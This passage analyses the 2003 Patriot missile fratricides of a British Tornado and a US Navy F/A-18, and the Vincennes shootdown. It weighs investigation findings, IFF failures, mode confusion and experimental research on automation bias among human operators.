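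In a 1992 working paper, Hawley warned that people have trouble overseeing automated systems and urged the Army to be cautious with automatic mode. The Army instead shortened the training of Patriot operators and staffed the crews with less experienced soldiers. Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, adds that operational tests had shown that the computer misclassified tracks. The developers did not fully correct the fault, and operators, who did not learn about it in training, went on believing that Patriot would not confuse an aircraft with a missile. Hawley writes that the Patriot force taught its crews "Reacting quickly, engaging early, and trusting the system without question."

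### Patriot's task in the invasion

After the 2003 invasion of Iraq, the Pentagon asked the Defense Science Board (2005), a committee of outside advisers, to examine how Patriot had performed. The board's task force reported that Patriot was assigned to defend against ballistic missiles, not aircraft, though crews could fire at anti-radiation missiles in self-defense.

No Iraqi aircraft flew during the war, according to the Los Angeles Times, so every aircraft in the sky belonged to the coalition. A Patriot crew therefore had no reason to fire at anything its computer displayed as an aircraft. The danger to friendly pilots was that the computer would display their aircraft as missiles.

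*Blue On Blue* (Riggs, 2004) describes an incident that Riggs saw before the fighting began, as a television journalist attached to a Patriot battalion in Kuwait. Soldiers in the battalion's operations center were watching what appeared to be an incoming ballistic missile when an employee of Raytheon, Patriot's manufacturer, threw open the door and shouted at them not to shoot. The soldiers told Riggs that they had almost shot down a Navy F-18. More often, the false tracks matched no object at all. Commanders and soldiers said they had never seen such tracks until they came to Kuwait, and Raytheon's trainer couldn't get the system to reproduce them for practice.

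A Patriot battery in Jordan had the same problem in the months before the invasion. According to an internal Army report that Riggs quotes, nobody told the Patriot units supporting the Marines in Kuwait, and sharing the information could have reduced the problem. *Operation Iraqi Freedom* (2003), a U.S. Army information paper on air defense in the war, confirms that units in Saudi Arabia, Kuwait and Jordan did not tell one another about anomalies.

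The paper also describes soldiers' knowledge of Patriot's initialization data as "minimal." These data are tables of settings that affect how the system fights, and a crew that didn't know them would have found it hard to judge when to doubt the computer.

### Tornado ZG710

Tornado ZG710 was the second of a pair of British aircraft returning to Ali Al Salem air base in Kuwait after a mission over Iraq. Its crew, Flight Lieutenants Kevin Main and David Williams, had checked that the IFF switches were set correctly, and the pilot had just begun to descend. A Patriot crew was watching for ballistic missiles when its screen showed the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile coming straight toward the battery. The aircraft did not reply to an IFF challenge, and the crew fired. The interceptor hit the Tornado at 17,938 feet and killed both men instantly. It was 23:48 GMT on 22 March and 02:48 on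 23 March in Kuwait, so both dates appear in published accounts.

A Royal Air Force board of inquiry investigated in parallel with the US Army. It had the Tornado's data recorder, the wreckage, and statements from British and American witnesses. The Ministry of Defence's published summary lists eight contributory factors without ranking them. Five concern Patriot and how the Army used it: the classification criteria, the rules of engagement, firing doctrine and training, the battery's isolation, and its IFF procedures. The other three are the fault in the Tornado's IFF, the planning of the airspace, and the instructions given to aircrew.

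The Patriot computer identified anti-radiation missiles using criteria that covered the many types available worldwide. The board called these criteria "very broad" and found that the Tornado's flight profile met them as the friendly aircraft began its descent to land. The computer had applied them correctly, but the board thought the criteria should have been much tighter and based on the weapons Iraq was known to have.

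The board confirmed that the crew had complied with the self-defense rules of engagement, but found those rules too weak to stop a crew from firing at a misclassified friendly aircraft. The rules depended on how the computer classified an aircraft, so they provided no separate check on that classification.

Before the engines started, ground crew tested the Tornado's encrypted Mode 4 IFF and found it working. A British air defense unit that regularly checked the IFF of departing aircraft logged no fault either. Yet the board found no firm evidence that the Tornado had answered any IFF challenge during the mission. It ruled out external damage and concluded that the navigator had not switched the IFF off, by accident or on purpose. The suspected power failure might not have triggered a cockpit warning.

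The airmen could not follow the procedures for flying home with a failed IFF unless they knew it had failed. The board also found the instructions on flying without IFF misleading.

The battery's Mode 4 IFF interrogator worked throughout. The board believed that the battery's lack of Mode 1 codes made the accident more likely. That is true only if the Tornado could still reply in Mode 1, which it could not have done if a power failure had disabled its whole transponder. The published summary does not establish which modes had failed.

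The battery's communications equipment was still in transit, so it depended on a radio relay to its battalion. The board thought this might explain why the battery had trouble obtaining the Mode 1 codes.

McCarthy's MIT thesis, *A System Theoretic Safety Analysis of Friendly Fire Prevention* (2013), examined how these failures combined. He used a method developed by the engineer Nancy Leveson, which looks for missing controls across a whole organization as well as for broken parts. McCarthy concluded that the battery relied on Mode 4 alone to identify friendly aircraft. On this view, a broken transponder was foreseeable, and the more serious fault was the lack of any other way to identify the aircraft when Mode 4 failed.

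The crew had about one minute to decide whether to fire. The board described the crew as fully trained, but its training had covered generic threats, with little on Iraqi weapons or false alarms. Patriot crews also learned to react quickly, fire early and trust the system.

The board concluded that if the crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. The classification depended partly on motion, and the Tornado resembled an anti-radiation missile only during part of its flight. An aircraft approaching a runway has to slow down, level off or turn, while a missile homing on a radar continues toward it. Waiting would therefore have given the computer better evidence, but it would also have given a real missile more time to reach the battery. The board did not publish an estimate of how long the crew would have had to wait, so its finding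 does not show that they could safely have waited long enough in the minute they had to decide.

Hawley gives a decision time of less than 10 seconds, much shorter than the board's estimate of about a minute. The board's estimate is better supported because the board had access to the Tornado's data recorder and to witnesses. Hawley mentions his figure in passing, in a discussion of ballistic missiles. The two figures may measure different intervals, and neither Hawley nor the board explained when the interval began.

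The Tornado followed the published heights and speeds for its return, but those procedures did not account for the locations of the Patriot batteries or the areas their missiles were likely to cover. The board thought the aircraft might have taken a different route if the procedures had accounted for them.

The American investigation gave a simpler explanation. US Central Command, which ran the war, attributed the misidentification to the failed transponder, according to the American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). Central Command also found that the crew had fired in "perceived self-defense" under the existing rules, had not been negligent, and should face no punishment.

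The British board agreed that a Mode 4 reply would have prevented the shot, but it also listed other factors. The transponder failure explains only why the battery couldn't recognize the aircraft as friendly. The computer displayed the aircraft as a missile because its criteria for identifying missiles were broad.

The published British recommendations deal mostly with matters under British control. They include closer coordination over the use of airspace and research into how the Tornado's IFF could fail. The commander of the RAF's Strike Command added that every aircraft should complete an IFF check with a control authority after takeoff, and that the cockpit warning should respond to every type of failure. The board asked British liaison officers to follow up on what the Americans did about Patriot.

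### The F-16 and the Patriot radar

Two days after the Tornado was shot down, a Patriot radar locked on to a US Air Force F-16 about 30 miles south of Najaf. The pilot fired an AGM-88 anti-radiation missile, which damaged the radar but injured nobody. The Patriot crew in Kuwait had mistaken the Tornado for this type of missile.

Accounts differ on the date of the incident, but the evidence for 24 March is good. Central Command announced on Tuesday 25 March that it had happened on Monday, according to Fox News' *F-16 Fires on Patriot Missile Battery*. The Los Angeles Times also gives 24 March. Accounts that give 25 March probably use the date of the announcement by mistake.

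According to Trench Art's account of the clash, the Air Force said the pilot had not known the radar belonged to a Patriot. The Defense Science Board likewise wrote that the pilot mistook the battery for an enemy missile system. It counted the event as a third fratricide incident, although nobody died. The Los Angeles Times wrote that the battery had locked on in preparation for firing, but the task force's public summary doesn't mention this.

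Other pilots knew that Patriots were tracking them. Trench Art quotes Benjamin Lambeth's history of the air campaign, *The Unseen War*, in which many allied pilots describe Patriot as more dangerous to them than any Iraqi missile. When a Patriot radar locked on to their aircraft, pilots released chaff, maneuvered hard and called the AWACS radar planes for help. One F-16 pilot said Patriots had been locking on to them regularly, and was glad the damaged radar could no longer do so.

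### The F/A-18 of Nathan White

After a Patriot shot down the Tornado, some batteries put their launchers on standby. The computer could still track and classify objects in automatic mode, but it could not fire until an operator returned a launcher to ready. Hawley writes that commanders apparently wanted a "second look" before an engagement. Standby gave them that only if everyone remembered that readying a launcher would release any shot the computer had already selected.

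Shortly after midnight on 2 April, Lieutenant Nathan White and another F/A-18 pilot were flying back to the carrier *Kitty Hawk* from a mission over central Iraq. Hawley describes what happened near Karbala in four steps:

1. Electromagnetic interference produced a false track of a ballistic missile.
2. The tactical director at the battalion's command post ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." He wanted to prepare for an engagement and did not mean to begin one.
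3. The batteries were in automatic mode for ballistic missiles. As soon as a launcher became ready, the computer had both a target and the means to attack it, so it fired.
4. The interceptor approached the place where the missile should have been and switched on its own seeker. The seeker found White's aircraft instead.

The third step is an example of mode confusion, in which a person gives a machine an instruction without realizing or remembering how the machine will respond in its current mode. In semi-automatic mode, the director's order would have readied the launchers and left the decision to fire with a person, but in automatic mode it removed the only thing preventing a launch. Hawley thinks the director either didn't know the batteries were in automatic mode or forgot under pressure.

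Hawley doesn't identify the source of the interference, but Postol proposed one in MIT Technology Review's *Preventing "Fratricide"* (2005). A radar calculates an object's distance by timing the echo of its own signal, so a signal from another radar may register as an echo from an object that isn't there. Postol suggested that Patriot batteries close to one another had created false targets in this way, and that their computers had then associated these with real aircraft nearby. John Pike, director of the research group GlobalSecurity.org, said the Army had never planned to operate so many Patriot batteries so near to one another and to other radars.

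Postol's idea fits the crowded deployment and the false tracks seen in Kuwait, but it remains a hypothesis. He also thought the interceptors themselves had a fault, because they should have searched only a limited area but changed course considerably to reach the friendly aircraft.

Riggs had left the battery before the shootdown and relied on unnamed Army sources for what happened that night. They told him that the screen showed a highly credible missile symbol, unlike the false tracks the crew had seen before. The symbol indicated that several batteries were tracking the object. The computer also displayed a launch point in Iraq and predicted that the missile would hit the crew's battery.

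An officer at the battalion's command post then ordered the launchers made ready to fire, which caused the system to launch two interceptors automatically. The operators could have opened a display showing whether the object was flying at the speed of a missile or an aircraft, but the interceptors launched before anyone checked.

White radioed that he had seen the launches as two white flashes in his night-vision equipment. He tried to evade, but the missiles destroyed his aircraft in less than 10 seconds, his father recalled in NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown*. The Patriot screens showed the target as destroyed, and the crews celebrated, believing they had stopped a missile.

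The other F/A-18 was also nearly shot down. According to Riggs's sources, its symbol suddenly changed from an unknown object to a ballistic missile on the screens of a second battery, about 100 miles to the south. That crew had orders to launch, but it was farther from the apparent threat and so had more time. It waited to examine the flight data and did not fire. If the account is right, crews could use the equipment's data to detect the error when they had time to check it and chose to do so.

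### Differences between Hawley and the official findings

Central Command released a summary of its investigation in December 2004, more than 20 months after White's death. The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) describes the sequence. One battery identified the aircraft as an Iraqi missile and notified the battalion's command center, which gave the track the same label. Seconds later, a second battery nearer the front also mistook the aircraft for a missile and decided it was aimed at the battery and the troops under its protection. The matching reports made all three groups "increasingly confident" that they were watching the same hostile missile.

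| | Hawley's 2017 account | Central Command's summary |
|---|---|---|
| The object on the screen | A false track caused by interference | White's aircraft, mistaken for a missile |
| Purpose of the order | To prepare the launchers | To intercept the supposed missile |
| Reason for the launch | The batteries were in automatic mode | The command center put the battery in launch status |
| Conduct of the soldiers | They did what they had been trained to do | They violated procedures for obtaining launch status |
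| Discipline | An Army board recommended a reprimand | None |

The disagreement about the order is smaller than newspaper reports suggest. The Washington Post wrote that the command center had ordered two missiles launched. But according to the summary, as quoted by NBC News, the center "ordered the targeted battery to launch status" and two interceptors followed. This is close to Hawley's description, and Riggs's sources also said an order about the launchers had set off an automatic launch.

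The accounts differ mainly over what the command center wanted. Central Command wrote that its staff had to launch quickly, while Hawley believes the tactical director had not yet decided to fire. Central Command mentioned a procedural violation in preparing the battery but gave no details, so its summary neither confirms nor rules out confusion about the mode.

The evidence is less clear about what the computer was tracking. Hawley's earlier writing does not match his later account. He described the F/A-18 as "misclassified" in 2007 and again in *Not by widgets alone* (Armed Forces Journal, 2011). Misclassification implies that the radar had detected the real aircraft, whereas a false track does not correspond to any real object. The Defense Science Board also wrote that Patriot had classified the aircraft as a ballistic missile.

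Postol's hypothesis could reconcile these descriptions, because it involves false signals that the computer attached to a real aircraft. It also fits the change in the second F/A-18's symbol. However, Riggs reported that none of the battalion's data recorders was working, which made it almost impossible to reconstruct the event accurately.

Either explanation weakens the evidence that reassured the crews. Reports of the same missile from two batteries are strong confirmation only if the batteries' errors are independent. Batteries that interfere with each other's radars, or share tracks over a network, can repeat a single error. Each soldier might then reasonably treat the other reports as confirmation, although they added little information.

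The two accounts of discipline may both be correct. A Central Command spokeswoman said in 2004 that no punishment was warranted. Hawley writes that an Army board recommended a general officer reprimand for the tactical director because he hadn't stopped the engagement after the launch, but doesn't say whether the Army issued one. Hawley considered the recommendation unfair and influenced by hindsight. If the missiles reached White in less than 10 seconds, the director would have had only that long to recognize an error that three groups of soldiers had missed and order an abort. White's father, a former Air Force pilot, told the Washington Post that he did not hold the soldiers responsible.

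### The Defense Science Board's findings

The Defense Science Board's task force worked from August 2003 to June 2004 and published a short summary of its classified report in January 2005. It judged Patriot's defense against missiles a "substantial success". Patriot engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas it was defending. The task force counted eight engagements as successes, because enough other sensors had observed them, and the ninth as a probable success. The U.S. Army's *Army Announces Patriot Missile System's Performance In Operation Iraqi Freedom* (2004) had claimed that all nine were successes, without this qualification. The task force also noted that the Iraqi missiles were relatively slow and, unlike the Scuds in 1991, did not break up in flight.

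The task force found that the fratricides involved complex chains of failures and that investigators often lacked the data to establish exact causes. It identified three general shortfalls.

The first was IFF. Mode 4 had "performed very poorly" in the war, as in many training exercises, and the task force was puzzled that the problem had never attracted enough support for a lasting fix. In Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), Philip Coyle, a former head of the Pentagon's test office, said joint tests in the early 1990s had already revealed communications problems when air defense systems had to distinguish friend from foe.

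The second problem was the lack of a shared air picture. Patriot, Aegis and AWACS did not have the communication links and software to exchange data and match their tracks, though planners tended to assume that they did both. The task force wrote that a Patriot battery could be "very much alone". Its closest connection was to its battalion, and even that was sometimes weak, as it was for the crew that shot down the Tornado.

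The third problem was the way Patriot operated. Its largely automatic procedures, and the training to trust its software, suited the conditions it was designed for, a heavy missile attack with few friendly aircraft. Conditions in Iraq were almost the opposite. In 30 days, crews carried out nine ballistic missile engagements, while coalition aircraft flew some 41,000 sorties. The task force called this a 4,000-to-1 ratio of friendly to enemy objects, though these figures give about 4,600 to 1. It recommended giving operators more control, which would require changes to software, displays and training.

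The size of the deployment also increased the chance of a rare error. The task force counted up to 40 American fire units (each a radar and its launchers) and 22 from coalition countries, while the Army counted 41 American and 13 coalition batteries. Neither explained the difference. Using a rounded figure of 60 units, the task force estimated millions of opportunities for a Patriot to observe a friendly aircraft. Multiplying 60 units by 41,000 flights gives 2.46 million, though each unit could detect only the flights within its range. Even a very small error rate could therefore produce a few shootdowns.

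### What "two out of 11" counts

Hawley expresses the risk differently, writing that two of Patriot's 11 ballistic missile engagements, or 18 percent, were fratricides. His total matches the Defense Science Board's figures of nine engagements of Iraqi missiles and two of friendly aircraft. Calling all 11 ballistic missile engagements is slightly wrong, because the battery that fired at the Tornado had classified it as an anti-radiation missile. In 2007, Hawley described the figure more accurately as the number of engagements by American Patriot units, though the Defense Science Board's summary doesn't state whether American units carried out all nine successful engagements.

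The figure of 11 is the number of times Patriot fired at a target. The number of interceptors fired can be higher because a battery may fire more than one at the same target, as the battery that shot down White did. NBC News reported a White House official's figure of 22 Patriots fired during the war. The 11 also exclude Iraqi missiles that Patriot did not engage. Arms Control Today's *Patriot Scorecard Mixed; PAC-3 Use Limited* cites a Central Command spokeswoman who said batteries had let six other Iraqi missiles go because of where they were predicted to land.

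The count of 11 also excludes false tracks that crews ignored and near misses such as the one involving White's companion. It also ended early because, after 2 April, the Air Force withdrew the batteries' authority to fire independently, and they fired no more missiles during the war.

The 18 percent figure is the share of Patriot's targets that were friendly. The chance that Patriot would shoot down a friendly aircraft on any given sortie was far smaller, about one in 20,500, based on two losses in 41,000 sorties. The 18 percent depends heavily on how many missiles Iraq fired. If Patriot had engaged 98 Iraqi missiles and made the same two mistakes, the same three airmen would have died, but the share would have been 2 percent.

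## Automation bias and how far it explains these losses

In both Patriot shootdowns, soldiers acted on a computer's wrong classification. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) presents the losses as a case of automation bias that the Army had built into its doctrine and training. Automation bias means giving a machine's output more weight than the evidence warrants. A crew's reliance on a wrong classification is not enough to establish the bias, because relying on a machine that is usually right can be sensible.

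### The two forms of the bias

Automation bias leads to errors of commission and errors of omission. In an error of commission, a person acts on a wrong output without checking it or despite evidence against it. A Patriot crew that fires on a friendly aircraft because its screen shows a missile may have made this error. In an error of omission, a person misses a problem because the machine did not flag it, as when an operator overlooks a real missile because no alert appeared.

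People also make the opposite error of rejecting automation they should trust, which researchers call algorithm aversion. In a 1997 paper, Raja Parasuraman and Victor Riley called excessive reliance on automation "misuse" and the neglect of useful automation "disuse". Hawley uses the same vocabulary when he lists "automation misuse" by Patriot crews among the major contributors to the 2003 losses.

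Complacency, a loss of alertness after a long period without trouble, can produce the same accident. The general in charge of the Army's air defense center described the problem in Patriot units as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic." Complacency may make a crew slow to notice a track without making it less careful in judging the label, whereas automation bias may lead even an alert crew to accept a wrong label at once.

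Confirmation bias is the tendency to seek and favor evidence for what one already believes, whatever the source of the belief. In automation bias, the belief comes from a machine's output or lack of output. This distinguishes it from both confirmation bias and the scenario fulfillment that the Navy's medical advisers proposed to explain the *Vincennes* case.

Justified trust is hard to distinguish from automation bias. Suppose a computer classifies 99 of 100 tracks correctly, an operator working alone would get 80 right, and nothing shows which tracks are difficult. The operator makes the fewest mistakes by always following the computer, and the one error in 100 that remains doesn't come from bias. Trust is no longer justified if the operator skips a quick, reliable check or has reason to think the case is unusual.

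Soldiers may also follow a computer because their orders and training require it. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) write in *What is Human in Judgment?* that if procedures tell personnel to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy warrants, the organization's decisions are at fault, not a biased operator. Kahn's earlier paper with Probasco and Kinoshita uses "automation bias" more broadly, to include bias that an organization embeds in its rules. Under the narrower definition, a crew that followed its training may not have been biased, even if the Army trusted the computer too much.

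### Experiments with an automated aid

*Automation*, Linda Skitka's report to NASA, describes five experiments from her work with Kathleen Mosier and other psychologists, who did much to establish the concept of automation bias in the 1990s. In one, 80 students operated a simplified flight simulator for eight sessions of just over eight minutes each. They kept a moving target centered with a joystick, pressed buttons as their aircraft passed points on a map, and responded when gauges entered a red zone.

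Half of the students also had an automated aid that announced events and told them what to do. Skitka warned them that the aid could be wrong but said the gauges and map were always accurate. Of the 100 events, the aid failed to announce six and gave wrong instructions for another six.

| Average result per student | With the aid | Without the aid |
|---|---|---|
| Events missed, of the 6 the aid did not announce | 2.44 | 0.18 |
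| Wrong instructions followed, of 6 | 3.92 | – |
| Correct responses to the other 88 events | 83.03 | 71.85 |
| Correct responses to all 100 events | 88.67 | 83.68 |

Students with the aid missed about 41 percent of the unannounced events, compared with 3 percent for those without it. (Skitka's discussion gives the aided group 65 percent accuracy on these events, but the average in her results implies 59 percent.) Because both groups faced the same events, a general lack of attention can't explain the difference. Students with the aid still performed better overall, so these errors don't show that people would do better without automation.

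The students underrated the aid, estimating that it announced about 81 percent of events when it actually announced 94 percent. Those who felt that the aid had taken over responsibility for the tasks made more errors of both kinds, and the correlation with errors of commission was fairly strong, at 0.66. This suggests that people may rely on a machine they know to be fallible because they regard the job as the machine's, though a correlation can't show whether the feeling or the errors came first.

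In another experiment, 144 students worked alone or in pairs, and one member of each pair also had multiplication problems to solve. Neither having a second person nor adding the word "verify" to each of the aid's instructions made a significant difference to either kind of error. Explaining the two errors to students before they began reduced the average number of wrong instructions they followed from 3.84 to 2.59 out of six, but had no effect on omissions. The result for pairs is relevant to Patriot, whose crews also contain several people, because a colleague who shares a screen doesn't necessarily provide an independent check.

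Skitka then tested whether people ignore contrary evidence or never look at it. She gave 70 students a written scenario in which a cockpit computer and the engine gauges disagreed about which engine had failed. She told them how reliable each source was and varied the figures over 18 decisions. On a scale from −1 (always follow the gauges) to +1 (always follow the computer), the students averaged 0.01. In a similar test about a car, 69 students averaged −0.01. The students usually followed whichever source was more reliable and showed no overall preference for the computer.

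Skitka concluded that the errors of commission in the simulator came mainly from students failing to look at other evidence. This would suggest looking for checks that the Patriot crews skipped. But the students were told how reliable each source was and risked nothing by being wrong, and neither is true of a crew in combat.

Professionals make the same errors. Mosier, Skitka and Heers tested airline pilots with experience of highly automated cockpits in simulated flights. Making some pilots more accountable for their performance had no significant effect, but pilots who said they felt accountable were more likely to double-check the automation and made fewer errors. Some pilots also "remembered" expected cues that had never appeared, much as members of the *Vincennes* crew remembered a descent that the ship's tapes contradict.

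### Experiments on aircraft identification

Horowitz and Kahn used a task closer to air defense in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023). They asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to judge whether pictured aircraft belonged to their own military or an adversary's. After five practice rounds, each person had seven or ten seconds to identify each of ten partly hidden aircraft. In most rounds, the person then received advice from a supposed AI system or human analyst and could change the answer. Horowitz and Kahn randomly varied whether the advice was right and whether they described its source as extensively tested or still being tested.

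Horowitz and Kahn combined people's knowledge, familiarity and experience with AI into a single score. Their model predicts that people with the lowest score would change 20 percent of their answers after AI advice. The figure rises to 25 percent for those with somewhat more background, then falls to 16 percent at the highest score. The researchers attribute the rise to overconfidence among people who know a little about AI and think they understand it, but don't yet recognize its limits.

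The curve is weaker evidence of automation bias than it appears. It measures how often people changed their answers, and changing a wrong answer after good advice is sensible. Participants averaged only 2.65 correct answers in the five practice rounds, barely better than guessing, so many had good reason to accept help. Few people scored near the top of the scale, and only 25 of the 9,000 answered both knowledge questions correctly. The drop to 16 percent therefore depends heavily on the shape of the fitted curve.

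Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin repeated the experiment in May 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were aged 25 or under and had attended university. They measured errors only in the easier rounds with AI advice, in which participants could see enough of the aircraft to find the right answer.

Cadets followed wrong advice in 3.9 percent of these rounds, and the public did so in 9.0 percent. These percentages include rounds in which the AI was right, where this error was impossible. For rounds in which the advice was wrong, the researchers' model predicts rates of 8.3 percent for cadets and 18.2 percent for the public. Cadets were also nearly twice as likely to change an answer when the researchers described the source of the advice as well tested, but the description made almost no difference to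 the young members of the public.

The researchers also report that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45 percent of rounds, and interpret this as algorithm aversion. That figure is probably too high, because the analysis seems to include rounds in which the AI agreed with the cadet. In those rounds, a cadet who kept a correct answer would count as having rejected correct advice. The 236 cadets each completed five easier rounds, and four of the nine conditions involved AI advice, so about 524 rounds should have included it. The analysis contains 516 rounds, which is nearly all of them.

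The lower error rate among cadets is encouraging, but its cause is uncertain. The public took the survey in 2022, three years before the cadets, and did much worse in practice, with 52 percent correct against the cadets' 77 percent. The difference in errors remained after the researchers adjusted for practice scores, age, sex and knowledge of AI. The experiment did not test errors of omission or reproduce the experience of a Patriot operator who has trained for months with one machine and seen it succeed. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin cite a 2016 review that found people made more automation bias errors with consistently accurate aids than with aids whose accuracy varied.

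### The argument that automation bias caused the shootdowns

The experiments show that the bias exists and that soldiers may share it. To show that it caused a particular shootdown, someone has to establish four premises:

1. The machine's output was wrong.
2. The crew relied on that output.
3. Better evidence was available to the crew.
4. Checking that evidence would have changed the decision.

Skitka's simulator was designed so that all four premises could hold, because accurate gauges were always in view. A Patriot crew had no source of information that it knew to be perfect. The argument also needs a fifth premise, that the crew relied on the machine more than it had reason to, because the other four describe an avoidable mistake but not a bias.

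| Premise | Tornado | F/A-18 | Iran Air 655 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong output | Yes | Yes | No, except for labels that people had entered |
| Reliance on it | Yes | Yes, but perhaps not in a decision to launch | Very little |
| Better evidence available | Some | Some | Yes |
| Checking would have changed the decision | Probably, given enough time | Uncertain | Disputed |
| Reliance exceeded what the crew had reason for | Doubtful | Doubtful | No sign of it |

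### The Tornado

The Tornado loss fits the automation bias argument best. The crew fired because the computer had labeled the aircraft an anti-radiation missile. The missing IFF reply would have seemed to confirm that label, but it was already one of the computer's criteria, so if the crew treated it as separate confirmation, they counted the same evidence twice.

The premise that better evidence was available is only partly true. The battery had a poor link to its battalion, and the crew could not have known that waiting would probably lead the computer to reclassify the Tornado. The battery's computer may have offered a faster check. Hawley writes that after the war, the Army began teaching trainees how to query the system to confirm or refute a classification. The system therefore held relevant information, but earlier crews had apparently received little training in how to find it.

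Whether the crew trusted the label too much depends on what the crew knew. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita cite 2002 Army guidance that made automatic engagement Patriot's default mode. In it, the Army warned that operators would have very little time to decide once the system had classified a target as a ballistic missile. They also cite criticism that Patriot training relied on "rote drills". The training also left out the misclassifications found in operational tests.

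The Army therefore trusted the computer more than its own evidence warranted. The case against the crew is weaker, because the crew gave the label roughly the weight it had been trained to give. It had some reason to doubt the label, since Patriot had earned its reputation against ballistic missiles, and success against one type of target is weak evidence about another. But a crew that had never heard of the classification problem and thought it had a minute to live would need unusual independence to act on that doubt.

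Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita quote a researcher who diagnosed automation bias in Patriot operators who were "nominally in control". That description fits, since a crew that approves every label adds nothing to the computer's judgment, but it doesn't show whether the operators' psychology or their instructions were the cause. Hawley says both crews did what they had been trained to do, though he also calls their reliance on the system misuse.

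### The F/A-18

In the F/A-18 case, the argument depends on why the battalion's tactical director ordered the launchers brought to ready. If the purpose was to intercept a missile, as US Central Command reported, the command center's staff made an error of commission by accepting a wrong label and acting on it.

Automation bias has a smaller role in Hawley's account, in which the director wanted only to prepare the launchers and mode confusion led to the launch. The director presumably believed the report of a missile, since he gave the order, but preparing launchers is a sensible precaution even for someone who thinks a report has only a moderate chance of being true.

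The accounts also leave open whether a check would have worked. If the computer had mislabeled White's aircraft, the speed display that Riggs's sources mentioned might have exposed the error. If the track was an artifact of radar interference, its recorded speed might have looked like a missile's, and checking it could have reinforced the operator's mistake.

According to the same sources, the second battery checked the flight data and did not fire on White's companion. Its crew belonged to the same force and used the same type of equipment as the first, but had more time. Patriot crews did not accept everything on their screens, and the time available seems to have affected whether they checked.

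The matching reports from several batteries also make automation bias harder to establish. The crews were unreasonable to trust these reports only if the crews had reason to suspect that the reports shared a cause.

### Iran Air 655

Automation bias does not explain the *Vincennes* shootdown, because the ship's computer correctly recorded the airliner's climb and civilian transponder code. The officers would have been less likely to fire if they had relied more on the computer's data.

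Some researchers describe the case as the reverse of automation bias. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin call it algorithm aversion, in which Aegis identified the aircraft as an airliner and the crew rejected the identification. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita also write that Aegis identified a civilian aircraft, but say that the crew seemed not to recognize the information. Both accounts attribute to Aegis a judgment that, according to the US Department of Defense investigation, was the crew's to make. The computer held data from which a person could have inferred that the aircraft was an airliner, but it made no recommendation for the crew to reject.

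The supposed military code comes closer to a machine error, but the reply was probably genuine, and the identification supervisor attributed it to the wrong aircraft. Cox adds that the anti-air warfare coordinator accepted this because Iranian military aircraft were known to reply in both Mode 2 and Mode 3, so the civilian code did not seem to rule out an F-14. But the ship's main computer had never matched the Mode 2 code to the airliner's track, so an officer who trusted the computer too much would have had reason to doubt the supervisor.

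The case for automation bias is stronger if, as one theory holds, someone asked for data under the airliner's old track number, 4474, after the computer had reassigned that number to another aircraft. Ding (2024) argues in *Machine Failing* that the system should have alerted operators when it changed a number automatically. A person who kept using the old number because no alert had appeared could fit the omission form of the bias. Even then, the data would have been accurate for the other aircraft, and the mix-up could not explain the earlier F-14 report.

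The officers' reliance on other people explains more than automation bias does. Rogers's adviser had the altitude data in front of him but, like Skitka's students, failed to make a check. He trusted his colleagues, whereas the students trusted a machine. The aircraft identification experiments suggest that the two tendencies are similar, because the West Point cadets changed their answers almost as often after advice from a human analyst as from an AI.

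Scenario fulfillment may still explain why the colleagues were wrong, although Ding notes that later researchers have challenged it and blamed information overload and awkward displays instead. Neither explanation requires anyone to have trusted a computer too much.

### The influence of Aegis's reputation

Automation bias may still have affected the crew indirectly, through the Aegis display. The system displayed the airliner first as "unknown, assumed enemy" and later as an F-14. The crew might have trusted a label on a large screen in the most advanced warship of its time more than the opinion of the operator who had entered it. An officer who heard the F-14 report and then saw the same label on the screen might have counted one person's mistake as two pieces of evidence.

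Automation bias is a plausible explanation, but the evidence for it is thin. The "assumed enemy" label affected the decision because the task force's order and the rules of engagement gave it consequences, and they would have done so even if the label had been on a paper chart. The F-14 label came after the supervisor had announced a possible F-14 on the voice circuit, so many of the crew heard the claim before they could see the label. None of the main accounts quotes an officer who believed the aircraft was an F-14 because Aegis displayed it as one.

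The reputation of Aegis had a clearer effect on David Carlson, the captain of the frigate *Sides*, who in Cox's account kept his judgment to himself because he assumed that *Vincennes* had better information. *Vincennes* did have better sensors, but Carlson could not know that its crew was misreporting what they showed. His deference was reasonable given what he knew, but it meant that no one outside the ship challenged the crew's error. A warning from him might not have been enough, since Rogers had not followed up the same suggestion from one of his own officers.

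## Whether crews, organizations or software design caused the accidents

The Patriot crews trusted their computers' labels about as much as they had been trained to. The causes may therefore lie with the people who trained the crews, wrote their procedures or designed their equipment. The four competing explanations differ mainly in how long before the shot the decisive mistake occurred.

| Explanation | Central claim | Prediction | Evidence that would count against it |
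|---|---|---|---|
| Individual error | Particular people made mistakes that competent colleagues would have avoided | A better crew with the same equipment gets it right | Different crews make the same mistake |
| Normal accident theory | Complex, tightly coupled systems eventually fail, however hard people try to prevent it | Small faults combine in a way nobody expected | Someone knew of the fault and could have fixed it |
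| High reliability theory | Some organizations prevent such failures through expertise, wariness and learning | Accidents happen where operators lack experience and leaders ignore warnings | An expert and wary organization has the same accident |
| Software development lifecycle theory | Developers hear from users too late to correct dangerous designs | The accident comes from a predictable fault that developers left in place | Nobody could have predicted the fault, or better training would have dealt with it |

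### Individual error

Before the Pentagon published its investigation of the *Vincennes* shootdown, Pentagon officials leaked findings that overwrought sailors had misread the radar data and passed faulty information to Captain Rogers, according to Time's *Blaming Men Not Machines*. The official outcome was milder. The Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon Admits Error in Downing Iranian Jet, Clears Captain, Crew* reports that the investigation faulted Commander Lustig for not adequately verifying what he told the captain. General Crist had reported an administrative censure in his review, but Secretary of Defense Frank Carlucci told him to withdraw it, in a memo included in the U.S. Department of Defense's *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988).

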